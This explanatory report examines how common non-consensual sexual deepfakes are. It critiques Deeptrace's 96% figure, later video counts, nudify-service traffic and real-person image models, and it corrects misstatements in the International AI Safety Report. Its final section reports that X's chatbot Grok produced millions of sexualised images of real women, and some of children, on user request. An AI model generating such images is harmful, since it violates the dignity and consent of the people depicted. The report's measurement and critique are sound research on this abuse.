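# How common are non-consensual sexual deepfakes? The measurements and what they show

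## What sexual deepfakes are and what can be measured about them

A sexual deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image or video that shows a real, identifiable person naked or in a sexual act without that person's consent. The word "deepfake" originated in 2017 in a Reddit community whose members used early AI software to put famous women's faces into pornography. The software is now simple enough that school pupils use it on their classmates, and several countries have passed laws against making or sharing the results. It is hard to say how common the images are. Published percentages range from about 2 to 96, largely because some researchers counted videos and others counted people.

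Sexual deepfakes are one kind of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which is any intimate image made or shared without the consent of the person in it. Matlach, Oehmig and von Bredow (2026), in *Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) Abuse*, an explainer for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, also include photographs taken up a person's skirt, recordings from changing rooms, and private pictures that a partner passes on. NCII statistics therefore can't be read as statistics about deepfakes. For example, the explainer cites a representative study in which one in four people had experienced NCII at least once, but that figure covers real photographs as well as fakes.

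Researchers have no agreed vocabulary. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on investigations of image-based sexual abuse, lists four abbreviations for the non-consensual sharing of intimate media and two more for the artificial kind. It notes that "deepfake" alone is broader than any of them. A faked speech by a politician, for example, is also a deepfake. The press often writes "deepfake pornography". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) explains that activists object to this phrase because "pornography" wrongly implies that the person consented.

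Some of these differences change what a researcher counts. Ding and colleagues include threats to make or share an image, so a person can be a victim even if no image exists. Definitions also differ on what is "intimate". In late December 2025, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce thousands of sexualised pictures of women and girls, often by asking it to put the person in a bikini. Matlach and colleagues would count the bikini pictures because their definition includes semi-nude images, but a definition that requires nakedness or a sexual act would not.

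### How people make the images and where they circulate

People make sexual deepfakes in four main ways. A face swap replaces the face of a person in an existing video with someone else's. A nudify service is an app, website or bot that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. An image model tuned to one person has had extra training on pictures of that person, so it can generate new images of them. General-purpose chatbots and image generators also sometimes produce sexual images of real people when users ask for them.

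What researchers can count depends on how the deepfake was made. A face-swap video usually puts one person's face on another's body, typically that of a sex worker who did not agree to this use of her work. Researchers who count victims by face miss her. A tuned model is a single file, but Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out in *Deepfakes on Demand* that each downloaded copy could produce a limitless number of images. A nudify service may leave only a picture on its user's phone.

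The images circulate on dedicated websites, forums and social media, and in messaging apps and private chats. Researchers can observe some of these places much better than others. Anyone could visit MrDeepfakes, one of the largest dedicated sites, until it closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. Forums are harder to observe. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, had to register an account to read the deepfake section of one large forum, and they relied on an outside archive for 4chan, an anonymous forum where threads soon disappear. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, followed discussions on 4chan and Reddit and found members directing each other to file-sharing services and private messaging apps, which the researchers' data did not cover.

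### Stock, flow and views

Stock is the amount of material that exists at one moment. Flow is the amount that people add in a period. They are connected by simple bookkeeping:

stock at the end = stock at the start + additions − removals

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used both. They measured the size of the forum's deepfake section by its lifetime total of 104,418 posts, which is close to a stock. To see whether activity was changing, they counted new posts weekly from November 2024 to September 2025, which is a flow.

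Confusing stock with flow leads to mistakes about trends. If people upload 1,000 videos in the first year, 800 in the second and 600 in the third, and nobody removes any, the stock grows from 1,000 to 2,400 while the flow falls by 40%. A site's stock can also collapse without much changing elsewhere. When MrDeepfakes shut down, its stock went to zero, but the shutdown did not remove copies that users had saved or posted to other sites.

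Totals also depend on whether researchers count posts or the items in them. Across the whole forum that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied, about 5.6 million posts held some 48.5 million images, videos and links to files, or nearly nine per post. On a second site, a single post could hold a few images or thousands. Medeiros and colleagues counted 119,418 comments with an image or video attached over 165 days in a recurring 4chan thread devoted to making synthetic NCII, or a little over 700 a day. They used the pages' metadata and, for ethical reasons, did not look at the attachments, some of which may not have been sexual deepfakes.

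Views measure attention. Hawkins and colleagues cite a figure of up to 17 million hits a month for one deepfake site. Far fewer people could be behind those hits, because one regular visitor can account for hundreds. A large audience also does not imply a large number of victims on the site.

### Share, prevalence and exposure

The remaining quantities are fractions, and most of the confusion about them comes from the denominator.

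- Share = sexual deepfakes found ÷ all deepfakes found
- Victimisation prevalence = people who report that someone made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them ÷ all people surveyed
- Exposure = people who report having seen a sexual deepfake ÷ all people surveyed

The share of deepfakes that are sexual depends on how the researcher looked for non-sexual ones. Suppose a search finds 900 sexual deepfakes and 100 others, so the share is 90%. If a second researcher also searches places where people post satire and finds another 800 non-sexual deepfakes, the share drops to 50%, even though the number of sexual deepfakes hasn't changed.

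The denominator can also change when writers repeat a figure. Matlach and colleagues write that around 99% of online deepfake content features women. Hawkins and colleagues also give a figure of 99%, but as the share of *sexual* deepfakes that targets women and girls. The first denominator is broader because it covers all deepfakes, including those of politicians and those that impersonate executives to commit fraud.

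Prevalence and exposure are measured as shares of a population, so the results depend on who is sampled and what they are asked. Asking whether anyone has made such an image will get a different answer from asking whether anyone has shared one, and asking about "ever" will get more yeses than asking about "the last six months". Some questions measure neither prevalence nor exposure. Hawkins and colleagues mention a finding that 15% of American high school students had heard about a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school. In a school of 1,000 pupils, one incident with one victim could in principle lead all 1,000 to answer yes to that question.

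None of these quantities can be calculated from another, as an invented example shows. A region has 100,000 adults. A public website hosts 10,000 sexual deepfake videos of 200 celebrities who live there, and 20,000 of the region's adults have watched at least one. Separately, the 50 members of a closed chat have run photos of 200 private residents through a nudify service, once each.

| | Public website | Closed chat |
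|---|---|---|
| Stock | 10,000 videos | 200 images |
| Items a web count can find | 10,000 | 0 |
| People depicted | 200 | 200 |
| Items per person | 50 | 1 |
| True victimisation prevalence | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Exposure | 20% | 0.05% |

If uploaders double the number of celebrity videos without adding new faces, the web count doubles but prevalence stays the same. Prevalence in that column would double, with no change in the web count, if the chat's members nudified another 200 residents. To estimate the number of victims from the number of videos, a researcher would need to know the number of items per person and the fraction of all material that is public. A web count cannot provide that fraction, and it can provide the number of items per person only for public material.

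A survey would not measure the true prevalence here either. If 50 of the 200 people depicted in the closed chat ever find out, only those 50 can answer yes, and the measured rate for that group is a quarter of the real one.

### Consent and private material

An image alone does not show whether the person in it consented. Matlach and colleagues describe consent as specific to a use and say it can be withdrawn at any time, so the same file can be legitimate in one place and abusive in another. Researchers who count these images at scale therefore infer the absence of consent from the context in which an image appears.

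Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro inferred that the vast majority of content in one forum's deepfake section is non-consensual, because the section's rules allow only pictures of adults who meet one of several tests of fame. That seems a reasonable inference for celebrities. But the rules also exclude private people, so the section's size doesn't show how often they are victims. The evidence of non-consent is weaker for the 359,400 posts counted on the second site, because that total combines posts that users tagged as AI-generated, as fakes or as celebrity content. Some of the AI-generated posts may show people who do not exist, and some of the celebrity posts may be real photographs.

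Hawkins and colleagues faced the same problem with models that generate images, rather than with the images themselves. They counted a model as a deepfake model if its name or description pointed to a real person, including models named after a television character, which they assigned to the actor. They judged whether a model's purpose was sexual by looking for words such as "sexy" or "porn" in its tags and description. They did not run any of the models, again for ethical reasons, so they would miss a sexual model if its uploader left such words out, perhaps because the host forbids sexual images of real people.

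This kind of inference produces errors in both directions. A researcher who relies on names will count a performer as a victim even if she licensed her likeness. The researcher will also leave out a private woman whose picture carries no name, because to a stranger she looks like a figure the software invented. The second error is probably more serious for any estimate meant to cover ordinary people, since researchers recognise victims by their names and fame.

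Web counts miss private material. Hawkins and colleagues call their results "likely just the tip of the iceberg", partly because they could not see models that people share in closed communities. Some private cases come to light through victims, schools and the police. Medeiros and colleagues cite nearly 90 schools in 28 countries that have reported pupils using nudify tools on classmates since 2023, with at least 600 identified victims, more than 60 of them alleged in a single North American case. Shame, stigma and the expectation of blame keep many victims from reporting, so these tallies are best read as minimums.

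### The International AI Safety Report

Policymakers can find several of these quantities together in the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI. It grew out of the AI summit that governments held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated experts to advise on it. Its writers have full discretion over the text, which does not necessarily represent the views of those governments. The Safety Report summarises existing studies and recommends no specific policies.

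There have been two editions, in January 2025 and February 2026, and both deal with sexual deepfakes in section 2.1.1. In the second, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give four main findings on their scale and targets:

- 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic. This is a share, and the denominator is deepfake videos.
- 15% of UK adults report having seen deepfake pornographic images. This is exposure.
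- 2.2% of respondents in a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries said that someone had generated non-consensual intimate images of them. This is victimisation prevalence.
- The vast majority of nudify apps explicitly target women. This is a share as well, but of apps, and not of images or victims.

The first figure comes from a count that the company Deeptrace published in 2019, the second and third from surveys published in 2024, and the last from a 2025 study of nudify services. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) also included the 96% figure and introduced it as the result of "a 2019 study". The 2026 edition gives the year in its reference list but not beside the number.

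In the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that reliable statistics on the frequency and impact of harm from AI-generated fakes were lacking, and that most accounts of such cases "remain anecdotal". In the next year's edition, Bengio and colleagues found that more studies were documenting the rise of fake sexual content, but that systematic data on prevalence and severity "remains limited". They wrote that most of the evidence still came from databases of reported incidents, and comparatively little from systematic measurement or studies of whole populations.

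## Counting videos and websites, and the source of the 96% figure

The 96% figure comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report published by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that built deepfake-detection software and later changed its name to Sensity. In the summer of 2019, Deeptrace searched for deepfake videos and found 14,678. The report describes the method in an appendix, so anyone can see what went into the figure and recalculate it.

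### How Deeptrace counted

Ajder and colleagues collected their data between 1 June and 31 July 2019, from English-language sources only. They looked at three kinds of website and searched each kind differently:

- **Dedicated deepfake porn sites.** They searched Google for such sites by name ("deepfake porn" plus a word like "website") and followed links from deepfake forums. These sites held 13,254 videos.
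- **Mainstream porn sites.** They took the ten with the most traffic, typed "deepfake" into each site's own search box and recorded the number of results. One site had blocked the word, so they searched it by hand. The total was 802.
- **General video sites.** A search for "deepfake" on YouTube returned many videos *about* deepfakes, so they counted mainly the output of channels that publish little else. On Vimeo, Dailymotion and LiveLeak they used the keyword. They checked every video by eye.

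They did not print a total for the general video sites, but it follows by subtraction:

13,254 + 802 = 14,056 sexual videos

14,056 ÷ 14,678 = 95.8%

14,678 − 14,056 = 622 other videos

Of the deepfake videos that Deeptrace found, 96% were sexual. The same share applies to all deepfake videos online only if the searches caught the same fraction of sexual and non-sexual videos, and they probably didn't. A dedicated porn site gathers thousands of labelled videos in one place, while a non-sexual deepfake could be on any YouTube channel, and Deeptrace would usually miss it unless the channel specialised in deepfakes. Ajder and colleagues discuss a famous 2018 video in which BuzzFeed and the director Jordan Peele made Barack Obama appear to say things he hadn't said. Their counting rule would probably have excluded it, because BuzzFeed's channel mostly publishes other things. Their list of sources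 also omits Facebook, Twitter and Instagram.

Because the search found so few non-sexual videos, the sexual share depends heavily on how many of them it missed. The table keeps the number of sexual videos at 14,056 and varies the number of non-sexual ones.

| Non-sexual videos that really existed | Number | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|
| As many as Deeptrace found | 622 | 96% |
| Twice as many | 1,244 | 92% |
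| Five times as many | 3,110 | 82% |
| Ten times as many | 6,220 | 69% |
| About 23 times as many | 14,056 | 50% |

The true share could be as low as half only if Deeptrace missed more than 95% of non-sexual deepfakes. Sexual videos were therefore probably the majority in 2019, but the data cannot show whether their share was 96% or, say, 80%.

The count of sexual videos also has faults, though they affect the total more than the share. Ajder and colleagues couldn't tell whether some videos on two of the dedicated sites were made with AI or with ordinary editing software, but they included them. They don't mention removing duplicates, so a video posted on three sites may count three times. They call the sexual videos non-consensual without having checked, which is a fairly safe assumption for face swaps of film stars. They counted only videos, so the total leaves out still images, including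 those made with a nudify app that launched that June and had 95,464 active users within the month, according to its makers.

### Who was in the videos

Deeptrace also reported that the sexual videos showed only women, and that 99% of these women worked in entertainment. Both figures come from the five largest dedicated sites, leaving out the two with the doubtful videos. The researchers took names from the web pages and video titles, then looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to find each person's gender, nationality and profession.

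A Wikidata lookup works well for celebrities, even when an uploader has misspelled the name, but Wikidata has no entry for most private people. If someone had uploaded a video of a former girlfriend under her real name, the lookup would probably have found nothing, and she would not have appeared in the statistics on professions. The sites catered mainly to people who wanted to see celebrities, so the true figure was no doubt high. But this method would have produced a figure close to 99% even if a fair number of the videos had shown private women.

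### How the Safety Report uses the count

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states in its key points, "Studies show that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic." The plural "studies" and the present tense are both misleading, because the report cites only Deeptrace's count, which was by then more than six years old. The body text correctly refers to a single study ("One study estimated"), but the same sentence also mentions the 15% of UK adults who have seen such images and the targeting of women by nudify apps, as if one study had found all three.

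The 2025 edition has a more serious error. Citing Deeptrace, Bengio writes that the vast majority of "deepfake abuse" is aimed at female entertainers (99% on deepfake porn sites and 81% on YouTube), followed by female politicians (12% on YouTube). The YouTube figures come from 14 channels that host *non-pornographic* deepfakes. Ajder and colleagues listed the professions of everyone in those videos: 81% were entertainers, 12% politicians, 5% people in news and media, and 2% business owners. Men made up 61% of these subjects, so female entertainers were at most 39%, and the source doesn't class the videos as abusive.

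The 2026 edition leaves out the claim, but the claim has already spread. FactCheckNI's *Online safety in NI*, a fact-check of statements in the Northern Ireland Assembly from February 2026, quotes the passage in full without correcting it.

An unrelated 96% figure comes from Hawkins and colleagues, who examined over 2,000 image models tuned to depict real people and found that 96% targeted women.

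### Sensity's later totals

Deeptrace counted 7,964 videos in December 2018 and 14,678 about seven months later. That is an increase of 84%, which Ajder and colleagues round up to "almost 100%". Quartz's *Deepfake videos feature mostly porn according to new study from Deeptrace Labs* reports that the company used "roughly the same sources" both times, so the comparison is reasonable, although any source added in 2019 would have inflated the growth.

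The company kept publishing totals under its new name, Sensity. The Hindu reported that it had identified 49,081 videos by June 2020, twice as many as in January. Discover Magazine's *Deepfakes* described the number as doubling nearly every six months. New Zealand's Classification Office gives Sensity's total for the end of 2020 as roughly 85,000, of which between 90% and 95% were sexual. The total had therefore risen 73% in six months, a little more slowly than before.

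Each total counts the videos online at a given time, and together they show a roughly elevenfold increase in two years. They are the closest thing to a consistent series because one company produced them all. But some of the increase may come from the company learning of more sites each year, and the totals don't separate that effect from real growth.

### The counts of 2023

Several people published counts in 2023, and their results are hard to reconcile. The highest came from an independent researcher who asked for anonymity and shared the data with the magazine WIRED. According to WIRED's article, which the AI Incident Database (2023) reproduces, users had uploaded at least 244,625 videos over seven years to the 35 leading websites that host sexual deepfakes, either exclusively or alongside other content. The researcher counted 73,000 uploads in all of 2022 and 113,000 in the first nine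 months of 2023. WIRED called this a 54% increase, but it compares nine months with twelve. At the same monthly rate, 2023 would have ended with about 151,000 uploads, about twice the number for 2022. These figures can count the same video more than once, because a popular video can be uploaded to many of the 35 sites.

Genevieve Oh, a livestreaming analyst, tracked one well-known site. According to theSkimm's summary of her figures, it had 1,897 uploads in 2018 and over 13,000 by 2022, "nearly doubling each year". Those figures work out to growth of about 62% a year, whereas doubling every year would have produced about 30,000 uploads by 2022. It's also unclear from the wording whether 13,000 is the number uploaded in 2022 or the total on the site by then, so the figure is hard to compare with the other counts.

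The most quoted figures come from Home Security Heroes, a security website. It reported 95,820 deepfake videos in 2023, 98% of them pornographic, and a 550% increase since 2019. According to FactCheckNI, its researchers used a method similar to Deeptrace's. They searched for deepfake sites and forums, looked through popular porn sites and added 85 dedicated channels. The 98% therefore has the same weakness as the 96%. If the count were complete, there would have been only about 1,900 non-sexual deepfake videos in the world in 2023. The company DeepMedia estimated that people would share 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media that year, a figure repeated in Hacklido's *Revealing deepfakes with blockchain*. That forecast is uncertain, but if just 1% of those deepfakes were non-sexual videos, there were more than twice as many as Home Security Heroes found.

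The 550% figure appears to come from comparing two organisations' counts. Home Security Heroes' 95,820 videos in 2023 is 553% more than Deeptrace's 2019 total of 14,678. The two organisations worked from separate lists of sites, so the percentage mixes growth in the number of videos with differences in how widely each team searched. Measured from Sensity's 85,000 for the end of 2020, an equally good baseline, the increase by 2023 is only 13%, though neither percentage is a sound estimate of growth.

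Where researchers search also affects who appears to be targeted. More than half of the sexual videos that Home Security Heroes analysed showed South Korean women, Euronews (2023) reported. In Deeptrace's data, South Koreans were a quarter of the subjects.

| Date | Counter | What it covered | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Deeptrace | All deepfakes | 7,964 |
| July 2019 | Deeptrace | All deepfakes | 14,678 |
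| June 2020 | Sensity | All deepfakes | 49,081 |
| December 2020 | Sensity | All deepfakes | about 85,000 |
| 2023 | Home Security Heroes | All deepfakes | 95,820 |
| September 2023 | WIRED's anonymous researcher | Uploads to 35 sites with sexual deepfakes | 244,625 |

The last two rows can both be roughly accurate only if copies explain most of the gap between them. The larger number covers only sexual deepfakes on 35 sites, yet it is two and a half times the supposed world total for all deepfakes.

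Few of the people who repeat the figures mention any of this. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024), a survey study from the Alan Turing Institute, cites the 96% and the 550% in its review of earlier work. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, changed the date of the 14,678-video count to 2021 but kept the 550% rise "over 2019". In January 2026, members of the Northern Ireland Assembly used the 96%, the 98% and the 550% in a debate on online safety, and FactCheckNI judged that evidence supported the statistics.

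### The claim of 900% growth

The claim that deepfakes grew by nearly 900% by 2025 does not seem to be based on a count from 2025. The World Economic Forum's *How can we combat the worrying rise in the use of deepfakes* (2023) reports a 900% rise, but between 2019 and 2020. The figure probably comes from one startup's estimate, cited in an earlier World Economic Forum article (2021), that the number of deepfake videos rose 890%, from 14,678 in 2019 to 145,277 by June 2020.

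The starting point is again Deeptrace's total, but the end point is three times the 49,081 that Deeptrace's own team reported for the same month. If the 900% comes from these two figures, it covers a single year, long before 2025, and again compares one organisation's baseline with another's result.

The figure most often given for 2025 is 8 million deepfakes. Proofly's *The Emerging Threat Landscape 2024 2025* presents it as a projection, sixteen times the 2023 level, which is consistent with DeepMedia's figure of 500,000 for that year. A sixteenfold rise is an increase of 1,500%, so this projection cannot be the source of the 900% figure either. It also covers voice clones and video of every kind, so it does not measure sexual deepfakes in particular.

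### A closer look at one site

Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, made a narrower count but documented it better. In October and November 2023, they used a program to go through every page of the public video listing on MrDeepfakes, saving titles, tags, uploaders and view counts but not the videos. They found 42,986 videos, nearly three times as many as Deeptrace had found anywhere in 2019. Just 1,880 users had posted them. The videos had more than 1.5 billion views, compared with the 134 million that Deeptrace had recorded across four sites.

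More than 90% of the videos named the person they depicted, for a total of 3,803 people. On average, each person appeared in about eleven videos, but over 40% appeared in only one, and the ten most targeted celebrities each appeared in 400 to 900.

Han and colleagues then researched the 1,942 most frequently depicted people by hand, using search engines, news stories and social media. This is slower than a Wikidata lookup but can also reveal that somebody is not famous. Women made up 95.3% of the group, compared with the 100% reported in 2019. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, defined partly by follower counts (100,000 on Instagram, for example), yet 271 people, or 14%, fell far below the thresholds. The researchers found no online presence for 29 of them. Two uploaders had posted more than 300 videos of 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most of whom had few followers or none.

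The 14% is more likely too low than too high, because the researchers checked only the more frequently depicted half of the people, and someone who appears in a single video is less likely to be famous. It could be too high if some victims deleted their accounts after discovering the videos. The figure is the share of little-known people on a site that officially banned videos of them, so it can't be applied to sexual deepfakes in general.

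### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the shutdown and the vote as a single event and examined what happened on the three sites they were following: the large forum with a deepfake section for famous people, the second image site, and 4chan's board for adult requests.

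To separate the effect of the shock from whatever else was changing on each site, the researchers built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section. This is a weighted mix of the site's other pornographic sections, with weights chosen so that the mix closely follows the deepfake section's activity before the shock. After the shock, the mix estimates what that activity would have been without it, and any gap between the two is the estimated effect.

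The forum's deepfake section gained an average of 737 posts and 111 newly active contributors a week relative to its control. This was a large change, since the section averaged roughly 1,500 posts a week across the study. On the second site, posts tagged as AI-generated rose by 103 a week, while posts tagged as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly. The 4chan board gained about 3,300 posts a week.

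The timing makes it hard to attribute all of this to the closure. Activity on the forum began to diverge from its control in mid-March, around a compliance deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the closure. There were also so few boards to compare that even the strongest possible result had a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did not measure how much weekly activity disappeared with MrDeepfakes. Their data are good evidence that sexual deepfakes kept circulating and that other sites grew, but it is less certain whether the total went up or down.

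The researchers also read the text of 1,000 randomly chosen opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86.1% were requests for sexual deepfakes. Applied to the board's 42,234 threads, that is about 36,000 requests in roughly a year. Most requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, co-workers or classmates. Hardly any of these people would appear in a count based on Wikidata or celebrity sites. The number of images could be higher or lower than the number of requests, because some requests go unanswered and others draw dozens of replies with pictures.

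Sites have continued to close. In June 2026, US authorities seized the domain names of two that posted deepfakes of famous women, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). Repeating Deeptrace's search today would turn up a different set of sites, and a change in the total would partly reflect which sites were online at the time.

### The sexual share since 2023

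There appears to be no measurement from 2025 or 2026 of the share of all deepfakes that is sexual. The newest figure is Home Security Heroes' 98% from 2023, which academics still cite, including Han and colleagues in their introduction.

Recent estimates of how common sexual deepfakes are depend heavily on the site studied. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) covers 321 requests for deepfakes of real people on a site where users offer rewards for AI-made content. Of these requests, 24 (7.5%) were for sexual material, compared with 86.1% of the opening posts sampled on 4chan's adult board. Women were the targets of 289 of the 321 requests. The sexual share may be low partly because people are reluctant to request sexual material publicly. Someone who obtains a harmless-looking image model of a real woman can still use it to make sexual pictures in private.

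## Counting the tools, their users and the images they make

Counting public videos made sense when most sexual deepfakes were face swaps made for an audience. Customers on MrDeepfakes paid an average of $87.50 for a commissioned video. Researchers writing for USENIX, a computing association, compared that with an average of $0.64 on nudify websites, though the lower price probably buys a picture rather than a video. These cheap pictures may never be posted publicly, so researchers have turned to what they can still observe, such as the services, their traffic and the models people download. In one unusual case, they could count the images themselves.

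### The services and whom they target

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of nudify services. The researchers collected site names from campaign groups' lists and from articles recommending such sites, stopping after three articles, when no new names appeared. This gave them 24 websites, 20 of which were still online in July 2024. They went through each site as a new customer would and recorded how it presented itself, which features it advertised, what it asked about age and consent, and how it took payment. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photos, so they could not check whether the sites delivered what they promised.

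Of the 20 sites, 19 specialised in undressing women, which matches the Safety Report's claim that the vast majority of nudify apps "explicitly target women". Seventeen showed women in varying states of nudity on the landing page, and two others made the focus clear with a gallery or a line of text.

The claim is accurate for these 20 sites, but Gibson and colleagues write that they did not intend their counts to generalise. They chose sites that were easy to find, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, 19 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 75% to 99%. The finding also describes only the sites' marketing, as the researchers did not see any customer's pictures. Still, most of the people depicted are very likely women. Ding and colleagues mention an early study of a 2019 undressing app that could not produce images of men because its developer had trained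 it only on images of women.

The number of services depends on what counts as one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) lists 181 websites, found in March 2026 through search engines and links in social media posts. An analyst checked by hand that each could produce sexualised images. The list includes face-swap tools and general image editors without effective safeguards, whereas Gibson and colleagues looked specifically for undressing sites, so the difference between 24 and 181 is weak evidence of growth.

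### Visits, visitors and downloads

A widely repeatable figure about traffic is that YouTube and X sent over 5.7 million users to nudify apps between December 2025 and March 2026. It appears in the OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-written summary. The summary misstates its source, the report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, in several ways:

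- The institute counted 5.789 million *visits*, not people.
- The visits came from all social media. YouTube accounted for 1.82 million and X for 1.3 million, or 54% between them.
- The table covers December to February, and only the ten most visited sites.

Social media was also a minor source of traffic, supplying 3.6% of the ten sites' 161 million visits in those three months. More than half of the visits came from people who went directly to the sites, and a quarter came from unpaid search results.

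The institute's closest figure to a number of people is 40.1 million unique visitors a month across the whole list, although 21 of the 181 sites had no data. This figure seems to be the sum of each site's visitors, in which case someone who visited five sites would be counted five times. All of these numbers are estimates from SimilarWeb, a company that models web traffic, and the institute treats them as a guide to scale rather than precise counts. The list also includes general image editors, and some of their visitors presumably wanted to edit ordinary photos.

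Earlier counts used different lists. The research company Graphika looked at 34 providers in 2023, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* covers 31 sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gives traffic figures for ten.

| Period | Counter | Sites | Traffic per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Graphika | 34 | over 24 million unique visitors |
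| May 2025 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 31 | almost 21 million visits |
| October 2025 | Indicator | 10 | over 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 10 | about 54 million visits |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors |

The institute's ten sites had about five times the traffic that Indicator's ten had a couple of months earlier. Publicity around Grok may have increased demand, but the choice of sites probably explains most of the gap. Indicator reported that traffic to its ten sites had risen just 4% in six months, even though one of them had more than doubled its earlier monthly average. The trend at a single well-known site can therefore be misleading.

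App downloads have the same problem. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, searched Apple's and Google's app stores for nudify tools. eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* reports the group's April 2026 total of 483 million. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue cites 705 million from the same group, apparently from an earlier search in January. Lifetime downloads can't fall, so the two totals must cover different sets of apps. The group included apps because they could nudify a photo, and nobody knows how many of the people who downloaded them used them to do that.

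There is even less data on the use of bots inside messaging apps. The institute examined 901 possible Telegram channels and kept 148 that were relevant to nudifying, but that count doesn't show how many people used them. Mentions of the tools are also a weak measure of use. According to 404 Media, the institute's earlier study found 410,592 mentions over five years, more than 70% of them on X, and much of that traffic appeared to come from automated accounts.

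### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues studied image models tuned to depict real people, and their two best-known results come from different datasets. The first dataset contains every model that uploaders to one large public repository had tagged "Celebrity". These 34,439 models were downloaded 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

For the second, the researchers examined 15,349 models from two popular families on two repositories, leaving out models with few downloads. They judged that 2,083 depicted real people, and 2,008 of those (96%) depicted women.

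Neither dataset shows how many of the models people used to make sexual images. In the first, 14.5% of models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had the tag "nude". In the second, 257 of the 2,083 models had names that suggested sexual content, usually because the model depicted an adult film performer. Uploaders had reason to leave such words out, so the share used for sexual images could be anywhere from 12% to nearly all.

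Downloads average about 430 per model. One person may download hundreds of models, and another may download one and never open it. Uploading was also very uneven. One user uploaded 975 models, while half of the 2,804 uploaders uploaded just one each.

Ding and colleagues note that in May 2025 the repository banned content depicting real people. A repeat of this count would therefore show a steep fall, but that would not mean people had stopped sharing such models. In the second half of 2025, Medeiros and colleagues found 4chan users sharing 156 model files that targeted 141 female celebrities.

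### Grok's images on X

Researchers had a rare chance to count the images Grok made, because it posted them publicly in reply to users' requests. Interest surged on 31 December 2025, after Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. X restricted image-making to paying users on 8 January and tightened the rules again the following week.

The highest widely reported total, three million sexualised images in 11 days, comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the results. With AI assistance, the center classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, a proportion p of 0.65. The estimate is then a multiplication:

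4.62 million images × 0.65 = 3.0 million

A random sample of size n has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = 1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) = 0.0066

This is 0.66 percentage points, or about 30,000 images either way. The center's figure for children is less certain because it comes from only 101 images in the sample. The same calculation gives about 23,300 images, with a margin of roughly 4,500.

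Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a separate estimate for the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. They ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to identify sexual images, and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 41%, were sexualised pictures of women.

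*Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of 20,000 images collected from the week that ended on 1 January. Genevieve Oh, the analyst who had earlier tracked uploads to a deepfake site, examined 24 hours of Grok's output in early January. She counted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), and TechSpot reports that she put their share of the output at 85%.

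The last column of the table applies each share to the same 4.62 million images.

| Counter | What qualified | Share | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | 41% | 1.9 million |
| Bouchaud | Anyone in underwear, a bikini or similar | 53% | 2.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | 65% | 3.0 million |
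| Oh | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" | 85% | 3.9 million |

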